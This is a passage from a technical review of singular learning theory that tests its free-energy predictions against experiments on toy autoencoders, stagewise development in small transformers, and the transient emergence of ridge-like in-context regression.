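The same reasoning raises a problem for type B transitions, in which λ falls while the loss stays level. If ΔL is zero and the constants are equal, the simpler solution is more probable from the start. A switch to it as n grows is possible only if the constants initially make the more complex solution more probable. With Δλ = −2 and Δc = 10, the switch would come at n = e⁵, or about 150. Grokking is the proponents' main example of a type B transition, so any Bayesian switch behind it would depend on these constants,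 which most accounts of SLT leave out.

For the step from pentagon to hexagon, ΔL is −0.02055 and Δλ is 1.5. Chen and colleagues take Δc from a standard normal prior, which penalises a solution by half the sum of its squared parameters. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon, so its penalty is higher by 2.7535. With these numbers, the critical sample size is 601.

At n = 601, the hexagon's better fit lowers its free energy by 12.35, its higher λ raises it by 9.6, and the prior raises it by the remaining 2.75. Removing the prior term would move the predicted switch to about n = 445, while removing the difference in λ instead would move it to n = 134. The prediction therefore depends mostly on λ, but the prior accounts for about a quarter of the 601.

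The predicted critical sample size of 601 is approximate and quite sensitive to λ. It would be about 430 if Δλ were 1 instead of 1.5, and about 780 if Δλ were 2. An error of 1 in Δc would move it by about 55. Such an error is quite possible, because Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood. The values used for these terms omit the part that depends on the shape of the loss around each polygon, and the pentagon's prior term is only a lower bound.

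### What the sampler found

Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves around parameter space and, if it works properly, visits each region in proportion to its probability. At each sample size they generated ten datasets and kept 3,000 posterior samples for each dataset. They sorted the posterior samples by the number of corners in the polygon and the number of positive biases.

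The most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The formula gives odds of about 6 to 1 for the pentagon at n = 500 and the same odds for the hexagon at n = 700. Chen and colleagues inspected clusters of samples at both sizes and confirmed that the dominant polygon had changed. The pentagon's lead at 500 rules out a change at 134 examples, which the prior alone would give, and counts against one at 445, which λ gives without the prior.

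In a version with only four inputs, the square has zero loss, so it should dominate at every sample size, and it did. In a version with five, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon. The formula also correctly implied that a square with one positive bias would never dominate, although its loss is lower than the plain square's.

The likelihood that Chen and colleagues give for the sampler has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the losses in their table do not. If the sampler used that factor, ΔL would be half as large, and the predicted switch would move to about 1,300 and be wrong by a factor of two. The agreement therefore assumes that the sampler used the loss as tabulated.

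The method also works only over a limited range of sample sizes. Below 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that many samples don't resemble any known polygon, and Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from those results. At 4,000 examples, the regions are so concentrated that most chains rarely leave their starting region. Within these limits, the experiment is good evidence that a formula derived for infinitely many examples can work with several hundred.

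### The training runs

Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 1,000 examples, using ordinary SGD in batches of 20. They started the runs near a square to make transitions easier to see. Most of the 30 runs had no transition. In the rest, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped quickly and levelled off again, and each plateau matched a critical point in the catalogue. They also started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100, and these settled on plateaus from the same catalogue.

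The runs contained eight different transitions between critical points. In seven of them, the network began to represent one more input. One run, for example, went from a square with a dead corner to a full square and then to a pentagon. In the eighth, a pentagon became a 5⁺-gon. At every transition the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, so the plots show "opposing staircases".

The estimates are decent for low-loss solutions. With carefully chosen settings, the estimator gave 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.0 for the hexagon and 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon, where the exact values are 7, 8.5 and 8.5. For some highly degenerate squares, some estimates recorded during training were negative because the sampler slid into a region with lower loss. Smaller sampling steps reduced this problem.

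The staircases are weaker support for SLT than they look, because this network could hardly have produced anything else. Each input that the network learns to represent fixes an arrow and a bias that were previously freer, so λ goes up as the loss goes down, whatever drives the learning. In 151 of the 153 possible pairs of the 18 catalogued critical points, the point with the lower loss has the higher estimated LLC. A network that moved at random to critical points of lower and lower loss would therefore nearly always produce the same staircases. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes how deep linear networks also learn in steps, passing a series of saddle points that each add one to the rank of the solution.

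### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that each dynamical transition has a Bayesian counterpart, or "antecedent", between the same two phases. The converse need not hold, because SGD may never make a transition that the posterior makes if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier.

One example is the move from pentagon to hexagon, which the sampler confirmed but Chen and colleagues never saw in training. With 1,000 examples, the formula makes the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon, yet the training runs stayed at the pentagon. Chen and colleagues say that the move may still occur with a low probability per step. Their calculations show that the 5⁺-gon is a true local minimum, where every small change except rotation raises the loss, so a run that lands there has to pass through higher loss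 to reach the hexagon.

For the eight transitions that occurred in training, Chen and colleagues looked for antecedents by checking whether the plotted free energy curves cross. They found likely crossings for six. The other two, which they call inconclusive, both start from a square with three dead corners and end at a square with two. The estimated LLC rises by only about 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other, while the estimates have standard deviations of roughly 0.8 to 1. Taken at face value, the central estimates imply that both switches happen with fewer than 25 examples, which is too few to trust a formula for large n.

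Even the six likelier antecedents of SGD's transitions have been calculated but not directly confirmed, and the sampler confirmed a transition that SGD did not make. With the estimated values of λ, the formula puts seven of the eight transitions, including the two doubtful ones, below 400 examples. For the step from a full square to a pentagon, Chen and colleagues calculate a critical size of about 380, or 327 without the constant. Their warning about small samples applies to all seven. The remaining transition, from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, should come at about 1,590 examples, long after the hexagon has taken over the posterior.

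With the 1,000 examples in the training set, the formula makes the plain pentagon about 30 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon. SGD went to the 5⁺-gon anyway, so if n is the size of the training set, this transition raised the free energy. The transition still counts in favour of the hypothesis, which requires only that the posterior would make the same switch at some sample size. The hypothesis is therefore hard to use in defence of the stronger claim that training moves a network towards lower free energy.

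### Later tests

The closest later test is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026). They extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the network earns, replaces loss. They predicted that training would move between plateaus through sudden drops in regret, with the LLC rising at each drop.

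Their network controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a grid. In the run they illustrate, the cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the mouse goes up or left with equal probability. Then it heads reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it can, and finally it goes straight to the cheese. At each change, the LLC estimate rose quickly while regret fell, as they had predicted. This is better evidence than the autoencoder's staircases in one respect, because the network has 15 convolutional layers and its LLC does not follow from a simple count of arrows and biases.

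In every run, the LLC also drifted downwards during the last phase, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues had not predicted this drift. It is a type B change in the proponents' scheme, so the scheme's two labels cover everything the LLC did. Elliott and colleagues followed the training runs and did not check whether a posterior switches between the same policies. They describe the exact relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open challenge.

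In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 60 toy autoencoders to test whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. The slope changed sign depending on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) argues mathematically that, with reasonable settings, the distribution SGD settles into locally late in training is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior. That could help explain why SGD stays in a region, but it doesn't establish that SGD leaves one region for another when the posterior does.

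### How the case does on the four tests

The Bayesian half of the case does very well on the test of derivation. Chen and colleagues calculated the losses and learning coefficients of the pentagon and the hexagon exactly, added a rough term for the prior, and predicted roughly where the switch occurs without fitting any number to the samples. They could not derive the training transitions this way. SGD slows down near any critical point, and explaining that doesn't require SLT. The free energy formula doesn't give the order in which a run visits the critical points or the length of each plateau.

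The formula also constrains the posterior. It would clearly have failed if a hexagon had dominated at 500 examples or a pentagon at 1,000. For training, the hypothesis rules out moves to a solution with both lower loss and lower λ, at least when the constants are small, but the catalogue contains almost no such moves.

Results on the two kinds of learning partly support each other. If a training run passes through its phases in the same order as the posterior would, the drop in loss per unit of added λ must shrink with each transition. One could therefore calculate the learning coefficients from the geometry and use them to predict the order of events in training. The recorded sequences fit this rule. The longest goes from a square with a dead corner to a full square, then a pentagon, then a 5⁺-gon, with ratios of about 0.029, 0.029 and 0.005. The estimates are too uncertain to tell the first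 two ratios apart, so the support comes mainly from the last step.

Changing the number of inputs from four to five or six changed the posterior's behaviour as the formula predicted. Changing the prior would be a cleaner experiment, because it leaves the loss and λ alone. Elliott and colleagues point out that a different prior can delay a Bayesian transition or remove it. In the autoencoder, halving the width of the prior would multiply Δc by four and move the pentagon-to-hexagon switch from 601 examples to about 1,040. SGD has no prior unless the experimenter adds something equivalent, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. The experimenter could then see whether the transitions in training shift too, but the antecedent hypothesis doesn't predict when they should happen. It would need a rule that relates training steps to sample size before the result could count for or against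 it.

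## Learning stages in small transformers

The toy autoencoder was small enough for researchers to list its solutions in advance and match each plateau in training to one of them. Nobody has such a list for a transformer. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the LLC throughout training, split training into stages wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network that matched the stages.

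The experiments used two small transformers. The language model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has about 3.4 million parameters and was trained on about 5 billion tokens of ordinary text. The regression model has about 52,000 parameters. Each of its training sequences contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where y is the dot product of x and a hidden list of four numbers, t, plus noise. The model has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Every sequence has a new t, so the model cannot memorise a limited set of tasks.

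### From a curve to a list of stages

The method is based on an analogy with Bayesian phase transitions. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in a transformer to be slower, but still separated by short pauses in which the LLC is steady.

To find the pauses, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or close enough to it, because a curve that only pauses on its way up or down may not quite level off. The boundaries therefore depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the saved checkpoints and the definition of "close enough", but once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgement.

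This gave five stages for the language model (LM1 to LM5) and five for the regression model (LR1 to LR5).

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which tokens follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions, learns common phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads develop |
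| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads develop |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts roughly zero every time |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the pairs in its input |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on very large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | More internal weights shrink to zero |
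| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

Four of the eight boundaries are peaks or troughs of the LLC curve. The other four, such as the one between LM1 and LM2, are pauses in a continuing rise or fall, so they depend more on the chosen tolerance.

### What changed inside the networks

For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the language model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training text. The match was closest around the end of the stage, when the score for this comparison was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value. After that, the model began to use more than the current token. Zeroing the parameters that encode token positions barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. During LM2, the model also became much better at finishing common sequences of three or four tokens than at predicting ordinary text at the same positions.

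In the induction circuit, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, and second-layer heads use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token. Hoogland and colleagues measured both kinds of attention on sequences of random tokens. Attention to the previous token grew in two first-layer heads during LM3 and LM4, and attention to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token grew in two second-layer heads during LM4. The model also improved at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, so it was making better use of the preceding text. For example, it became better at completing the name "Dursley" once the name had appeared.

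The stages don't separate these developments cleanly. The heads that later formed the circuit began to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had changed measurably, and the previous-token heads were still developing in LM4.

The regression model's outputs shrank towards zero in LR1. The hidden numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for a model that doesn't use the earlier pairs. In LR2 it learned to use those pairs. In LR3 and LR4 it kept improving slightly on typical sequences but got worse on inputs much larger than usual. Meanwhile, many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, fell to zero. A zero weight there switches off a signal, so the parameters that process the signal no longer affect the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. They trained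 this model without weight decay, so no explicit penalty pushed the weights towards zero.

### How good the match is

Almost any LLC curve will level off somewhere, so the evidence for the five stages lies in how well their boundaries match changes that other measures detect. Some of these measures come from earlier research on induction heads, so Hoogland and colleagues did not design them to fit the boundaries. But they looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, and many of the changes take thousands of steps, so boundaries in somewhat different places might have matched about as well. A stronger test would fix the measures in advance and compare the LLC's boundaries with randomly placed ones.

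The match between stages and changes in the models is also incomplete. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in stages LM5 and LR5, which take up 66 and 36 per cent of their respective training runs. They also found that the regression model stopped improving on later predictions in a sequence at around step 23,000, in the middle of LR2 rather than at a stage boundary, while its early predictions kept improving.

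Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds for each model. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, but LM5 split in two in three of the five runs. The regression model went through the same five stages in all its runs. The shape of the LLC curve is therefore consistent across seeds, but the repeat runs cover only the loss and the LLC, so the evidence that the stages match internal changes comes mostly from one run of each model. A one-layer language model provides a partial check. It began to use token positions at step 900, as the two-layer model did, and this was also a stage boundary. However, its LLC had fallen between steps 400 and 900, and they did not investigate why.

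For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tested whether curvature would reveal the same stages. They tracked the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measure the steepest curvature and the total. These statistics showed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, so the two measures are clearly different. But this doesn't show that the LLC is better at finding changes, because the boundaries used to score the Hessian were taken from the LLC. The curvature began to fall shortly before the change at step 23,000, which has no LLC boundary.

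### Falling complexity

Both the LLC and the loss fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. These stages matter most for the Bayesian account because a posterior never switches to a solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC, if we ignore the constant terms.

All three stages are therefore hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that every transition in training has a Bayesian antecedent. The autoencoder was unlikely to reveal this problem, because almost none of its possible transitions lowered both quantities. The hypothesis could still hold if the constant terms favour the earlier solution, or if the networks were not near critical points at the boundaries between stages. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that idealised Bayesian learning would not start in the more complex of two equally good solutions. They suggest that differences between Bayesian learning and gradient-based training may explain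 the discrepancy, and they call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

The label "type B" fits LR4 easily, since the LLC fell by 44 while the loss hardly moved, but it leaves this problem unsolved.

The stages with a rising LLC fit the formula, but this doesn't test it, because almost any stage in which the loss fell noticeably would also fit. If n is the 5 million sequences in the language model's training set, the fall in loss during LM4 lowers the free energy by 2 million, while the rise in the LLC adds only about 130. Even with n = 1,000, the figures are 400 and 60.

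### What the LLC estimates measure

All of this depends on the estimates. Each one is nβ times the gap between the average loss of randomly perturbed copies of the network and the loss of the network itself. An estimate can therefore rise because the perturbed copies have a higher loss or because the original network has a lower one.

We can separate these effects using the published figures if we assume that the test loss is close to the loss used by the sampler. For the regression model, nβ was 66.7. In LR2 the loss fell by 2.21, which alone would raise the estimate by 147, and the estimate rose by 149. The corresponding numbers are 21.3 and 21.4 for LR1, and 8.7 and 8.6 for LM4, where nβ was 21.7. The average loss of the perturbed networks hardly changed over each of these stages, possibly because the perturbations were large enough to destroy most of what the network had learned. The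 net rise in the LLC estimate therefore came almost entirely from the fall in the unperturbed network's loss.

In LR4, by contrast, the small fall in loss alone would have raised the LLC estimate by 3, but the estimate fell by 44. The average loss of the perturbed networks must have dropped by about 0.7, so the network had become much more robust to perturbation. The LLC therefore adds the most information beyond the loss curve in a stage that the Bayesian account does not explain.

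The setting γ, which pulls the sampler back towards the original parameters, creates another difficulty. Suppose the loss rises as ½hu² when one parameter moves by u. In theory this direction should add ½ to the LLC whatever the curvature h is. The average over the sampler's distribution gives

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

With the language model's settings (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), a direction with h = 1 adds only 0.09 to the LLC estimate. The estimate therefore depends on curvature, even though the LLC itself does not. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained network with different values of γ and found that the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. They conclude that exact comparisons with theory are difficult and that researchers must keep the settings constant when they compare networks.

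Values from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, while *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses 30 and 0.01 for similar regression transformers. A direction with h = 0.01 would add about 0.02 to the estimate with the first settings and 0.48 with the second.

A weaker pull (a smaller γ) can make the estimate too low, because a network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum and the sampler can move to weights with lower loss. This made some of the autoencoder's estimates negative. If the loss falls linearly with slope g, the effect lowers the estimate by (nβg)²/γ. With the language model's settings, a slope of 0.6 would lower it by 1.7, slightly more than the whole fall in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues did not show that this happened. The fall appeared with all five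 seeds, but a change in slope that occurred with every seed could also explain that. A larger γ reduces the problem but makes the estimate miss more of the shallow directions.

Hoogland and colleagues report that estimates are stable throughout training when the pull is strong enough, but say that no theory yet explains why this works. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) criticises SLT more broadly, arguing that its predictions apply straightforwardly only to the global minimum and need to be generalised for real networks. Elliott and colleagues, who found similar stages in reinforcement learning, likewise say that the estimator approximates the true LLC near a local minimum.

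The estimate may be the LLC of a different learning problem, for which the current network is close to a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues raise this possibility, and a theorem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives it some support. If the network's gradients in some region are nearly the same on the real data and a modified version, then under certain conditions the sampler follows almost the same path on both. An estimate from the real data might therefore describe the modified data just as well. To apply this to a transformer in the middle of training, researchers would still have to find the modified data and check the conditions.

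### How researchers check the sampler

Lau and colleagues say the sampler's step size matters most. Steps that are too small may keep the sampler from exploring enough, which makes the estimate too low, while steps that are too large make the estimate too high or cause the calculation to break down. When sampling goes wrong, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, smaller steps and longer runs. In their main experiments, they also discard the first 90 per cent of each run to keep only samples taken after the loss has levelled off. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used runs of just 200 steps.

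No single sampler setting works for every experiment. Lakkapragada used step sizes that differed by a factor of 300 between experiments. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) chooses settings by testing the sampler on deep linear networks, where the right answer is known. A version that adapts its step size to each parameter did better there than the plain version. This is a good check, but settings that work for a linear network may not work for a transformer.

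Most networks have no known answer to compare with, so researchers check whether the sampler is stable. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the sampled loss has large spikes or never levels off, or if independent runs level off at different values. These checks detect many failures, but they cannot detect the effect of γ on shallow directions, because a strong pull makes the runs more stable and more alike.

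The random error is easier to measure. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimates for the regression model with different sampler seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2. The falls in LR3 and LR4 are much larger than this, but the rise of 3.56 in LR5 is smaller. They also used the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother than independent noise would make it.

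Some newer work estimates λ from a variance instead of an average. In the theory, λ is both the average and the variance of nβ times the excess loss. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the variance, so an estimate based on it doesn't require the loss at the minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) develops a method of this kind and tests it on the losses u² and u²v², with a hidden constant and random noise added. It then applies the method to deep networks in the middle of training, where the true value of λ is unknown.

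### Whether degeneracy drives development

The paper's claims changed between versions. It first appeared in 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. An accompanying post, *stagewise development in neural networks*, describes the stages as discrete and the method for finding them as independent of the model and the data. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a workshop version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, also describes discrete stages. A later preprint had "drives" in its title where the published paper has "and".

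In the published paper, Hoogland and colleagues call the stages approximate and say that the divisions and their interpretations are specific to the paper's training runs. They describe the evidence for a link between degeneracy and development as suggestive, and leave the search for a causal connection to future work. This is a fair description, since they observed the LLC and the networks changing together but did not change the degeneracy to see what would happen.

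Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. But each setting affects much else about training, so the lower LLC may be a side effect of whatever improved the accuracy.

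Researchers can also change when a transition happens. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* examines how a transformer learns to predict line breaks by counting characters. The smaller the network's starting weights, the slower the transition. During the transition, the loss landscape briefly had a direction of negative curvature, as expected if the network was escaping a saddle point. This is good evidence that the starting weights affect the timing, but the experiment did not vary degeneracy separately.

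The regression model would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could stop the normalisation weights from shrinking at the start of LR3 while training the other parameters as before. If the LLC stayed high but the model still became worse on large inputs, the fall in the LLC could not be the cause. If the model instead kept its ability to handle large inputs, the collapse of the weights would be a likely cause. The experimenter would then have to free parameters in some other way to find out whether degeneracy itself matters.

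## In-context regression, where generalising comes before memorising

Each sequence used to train Hoogland and colleagues' regression model had a new hidden list of numbers. If the lists come from a fixed set instead, memorising the set becomes the best way to lower the loss. Transformers trained this way often learn a method that works for any list, and later replace it with one that works only for the lists in the set. In grokking, memorising comes first, so a theory that covers both has to explain why the order differs.

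### Two methods for the same data

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. As in Hoogland and colleagues' earlier experiment, the network has to predict y, which is t·x plus noise, where t is a hidden list of numbers. Each sequence now has 16 pairs (x, y), x and t have eight numbers each, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.125. Each t is one task, and inferring a task from examples in the input is called in-context learning. Every sequence uses one of M tasks, which the researchers drew from a normal distribution before training. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 and added a run with unlimited tasks.

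The general method is ridge regression, which estimates t from the earlier pairs alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X holds the earlier x's, y the earlier answers, and I is the identity matrix. The specialised method takes a weighted average of the M known tasks, in which task m has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Tasks that fit the earlier pairs badly therefore count for almost nothing.

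Suppose each task is a single number and the training set contains only the tasks 1 and 3. After one pair, x = 1 and y = 3, the specialised method estimates 3.00 and ridge estimates 2.67. If the true task is instead 2.3, which is not in the training set, and the pair is x = 1 and y = 2.3, the specialised method estimates 2.98 and ridge estimates 2.04. Ten such pairs bring ridge's estimate to 2.27 but move the specialised method's estimate even closer to 3.

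The specialised method has the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks, so ridge always has a higher training loss, although the gap shrinks as M grows.

### How the order depends on the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up. Its eight-layer transformer matched the specialised method with up to about 64 tasks. A threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data made the network more like the specialised method. Above it, more data made the network more like ridge, even though the specialised method would have given a lower training loss. In a smaller network, the distance to ridge fell and then rose again during training. The time of this turning point grew with the number of tasks, M, roughly in proportion to M^0.47.

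Carroll and colleagues examined this rise and fall more closely by testing each network throughout training on tasks outside its training set and recording the step at which its error on them was lowest.

| Number of tasks M | Course of training | Step of lowest error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Straight to the specialised method | 0–40 |
| 6–8 | Partial move towards ridge, then specialised | 1,360–1,860 |
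| 16–128 | Close to ridge, then specialised | 2,570–14,700 |
| 182–256 | Close to ridge, then partly back | 24,900–29,700 |
| 362 and above | To ridge, and stays there | 28,300–150,000 |

They also compared the networks' predictions directly with those of the two methods. They recorded each network's predictions at every saved checkpoint on the same 512 sequences, all from a task that every training set contained. Principal component analysis reduced these 8,192 numbers per checkpoint to the few directions in which the checkpoints differed most. The second direction tracked the difference between ridge and the specialised method. At intermediate M, the networks' paths bent towards ridge before turning away, and the bend grew with M.

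The first two principal components capture only 27.5 per cent of the variation. Principal component analysis can also produce smooth curves with turning points from pure random drift. Carroll and colleagues point this out, but trust the bend because it occurs when the error on new tasks reaches its minimum. That error alone shows that the general method appears and then fades.

### The explanation by trade-off

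The proposed explanation applies the free energy formula to two competing regions, one around ridge and one around the specialised solution. With few tasks, the specialised solution should have a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge, so the posterior never concentrates around ridge. With an intermediate number, the specialised solution has a lower loss but a higher LLC, because it must store more tasks. The posterior then concentrates around ridge at first and switches to the specialised solution later. With many tasks, the loss gap is small and the LLC gap is large, so the switch comes too late to appear in the experiment.

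To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. They took the value for very large M as ridge's LLC, and the values for small M as the specialised solutions' LLCs. The specialised solution's LLC rose with M and passed ridge's at about the number of tasks where networks began to approach ridge before specialising. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

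The loss term in the estimator, which raises the estimate when the network's own loss is low, does not explain this agreement. The specialised solution's loss rises with M, so that term alone would have pushed the estimates down as M grew. A more serious worry is that the sampler had not fully settled for the networks with the fewest tasks, and the crossing depends on those estimates. The LLC also stopped rising above M = 32, although the explanation implies that it should keep growing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks only partly implement the specialised method in that range. Above the threshold no network reaches the specialised solution, so nobody can measure its LLC in this way, and the claim that it is "much higher" is an extrapolation.

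The LLC during training gives weaker support. For some of the lower intermediate values of M, it jumped at about the step where the network began to leave ridge, as it should when a network moves to a more complex solution. At higher intermediate values, the jump was faint or absent. A general fall in LLC late in training may have hidden it. This fall occurred in all the networks and was similar to the one in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model.

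### Whether the theory fixes the order

Given the two solutions, the theory makes a testable prediction. Ridge has the higher training loss, so the posterior must favour the specialised method once n is large enough, whatever the LLCs and the constant terms are. No network first settled on the specialised method and then moved permanently to ridge as training went on, which would have counted against the explanation.

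However, this prediction depends only on the loss, so anyone who expects training to keep lowering the training loss would make it without mentioning complexity. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives roughly this rule for a related classification problem, stating that in-context learning fades if it ends up worse than what the network can store in its weights. In a synthetic version of the problem, in-context learning did not fade at all.

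The LLC adds a reason for ridge to appear at all, and a condition for when it should. At M = 64, where the network clearly passes through ridge, the explanation would have failed if the specialised solution had a lower LLC than ridge, unless the constants could offset the difference. A much higher LLC for the specialised solution at M = 2, where the network goes straight to it, would have been nearly as serious a problem. The measurements could have come out either way, so this case passes the test of constraint better than the autoencoder's staircases did. The success is still modest, because the researchers already knew about the detour through ridge, and a method that must store more tasks could be expected to need more parameters.

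The formula orders solutions by loss and LLC, not by whether they memorise or generalise. In regression, the general solution is the simple, inaccurate one. In grokking, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data, so any Bayesian switch between them depends on the constant terms. Carroll and colleagues accept that their trade-off does not account for grokking, but say that the lower-order terms of the free energy could. In regression, they assumed these terms would cancel.

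The theory can accommodate either order, but it needs different premises for each. In regression, n and λ determine the order and the constants are negligible, while in grokking the constants have to delay the simpler solution. This is the problem Friedman illustrated with his joined-up law. Measuring the constants in both settings could answer the objection, if they proved small in regression and large in grokking.

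### When the switch should come

The explanation correctly predicts that networks trained on more tasks move away from ridge later. The formula also predicts how late the switch should be, but that prediction is poor if n is the number of training sequences.

For M = 128, the network was closest to ridge after 14,700 steps of 1,024 sequences, or about n = 15 million sequences. With 128 known tasks, three or four pairs usually identify the right one, whereas ridge needs about eight. By a rough calculation, this makes a difference of about 1 in average squared error. At the switch, the LLC gap should equal the loss gap times n / log n, or about 900,000 if the loss is average squared error. But the theory measures loss as the negative log likelihood of the whole sequence, which multiplies squared error by 64 here, so the required gap would be around 58 million. That is impossible, because no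 learning coefficient in this network can exceed half the parameter count, or about 1.3 million.

Therefore, either training extracts far less from each sequence than a Bayesian learner would, or something other than free energy determines the timing. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative match, which they attribute to an unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection" in which loss and LLC are the main factors.

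The task threshold is a further difficulty, because a Bayesian posterior would always leave ridge eventually. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons why their networks stopped leaving it: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and a real difference between training and Bayesian learning. They reach no firm conclusion. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity matters. Too little training is a less convincing explanation, since Raventós and colleagues trained four times as long without moving the threshold.

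### Other explanations of the same fading

The pattern also appears outside regression. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) described it in a classification task, where the model slowly shifted from in-context learning to relying on stored labels while the training loss kept falling. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports it for sequences generated by Markov chains, again at an intermediate number of tasks.

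The change is often slow. In the classification experiments of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the old and new strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The new strategy was a hybrid that used both labels from the context and stored information. This looks more like a gradual shift in the mix of strategies inside one network than a jump between two regions.

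Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat it as a mixture from the start. They model a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising methods, with

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the loss advantage of memorising, and ΔK^β is the difference between the two methods' complexities after each is raised to the power β. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs. For each setting they fitted only α, β and γ, across 11 training runs. In regression and two other settings, the weights from the fitted model correlated at 0.98 or better with the networks' measured position between the two methods.

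This is also a trade-off between loss and complexity, but it doesn't use the geometry of the loss. Its complexity penalty stays fixed during training, so in SLT it would correspond to a constant term rather than to λ log n. The power 1 − α makes evidence build up more slowly than the number of steps, which handles the timing problem by fitting the timing. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the SLT account as only qualitative, because nobody can calculate the LLC of an idealised method without a network that implements it.

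They also dispute the threshold. In their simplest setting, where the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn, it kept drifting slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. If that holds for regression too, the networks above the threshold may not have settled permanently on ridge regression, which would remove one objection to the Bayesian account.

A more radical alternative does without competing solutions. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied models with fixed features, which learn only how to combine them. Such models pick up simple polynomial parts of the target before complicated ones. For the next input x, ridge is approximately proportional to

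(Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x,

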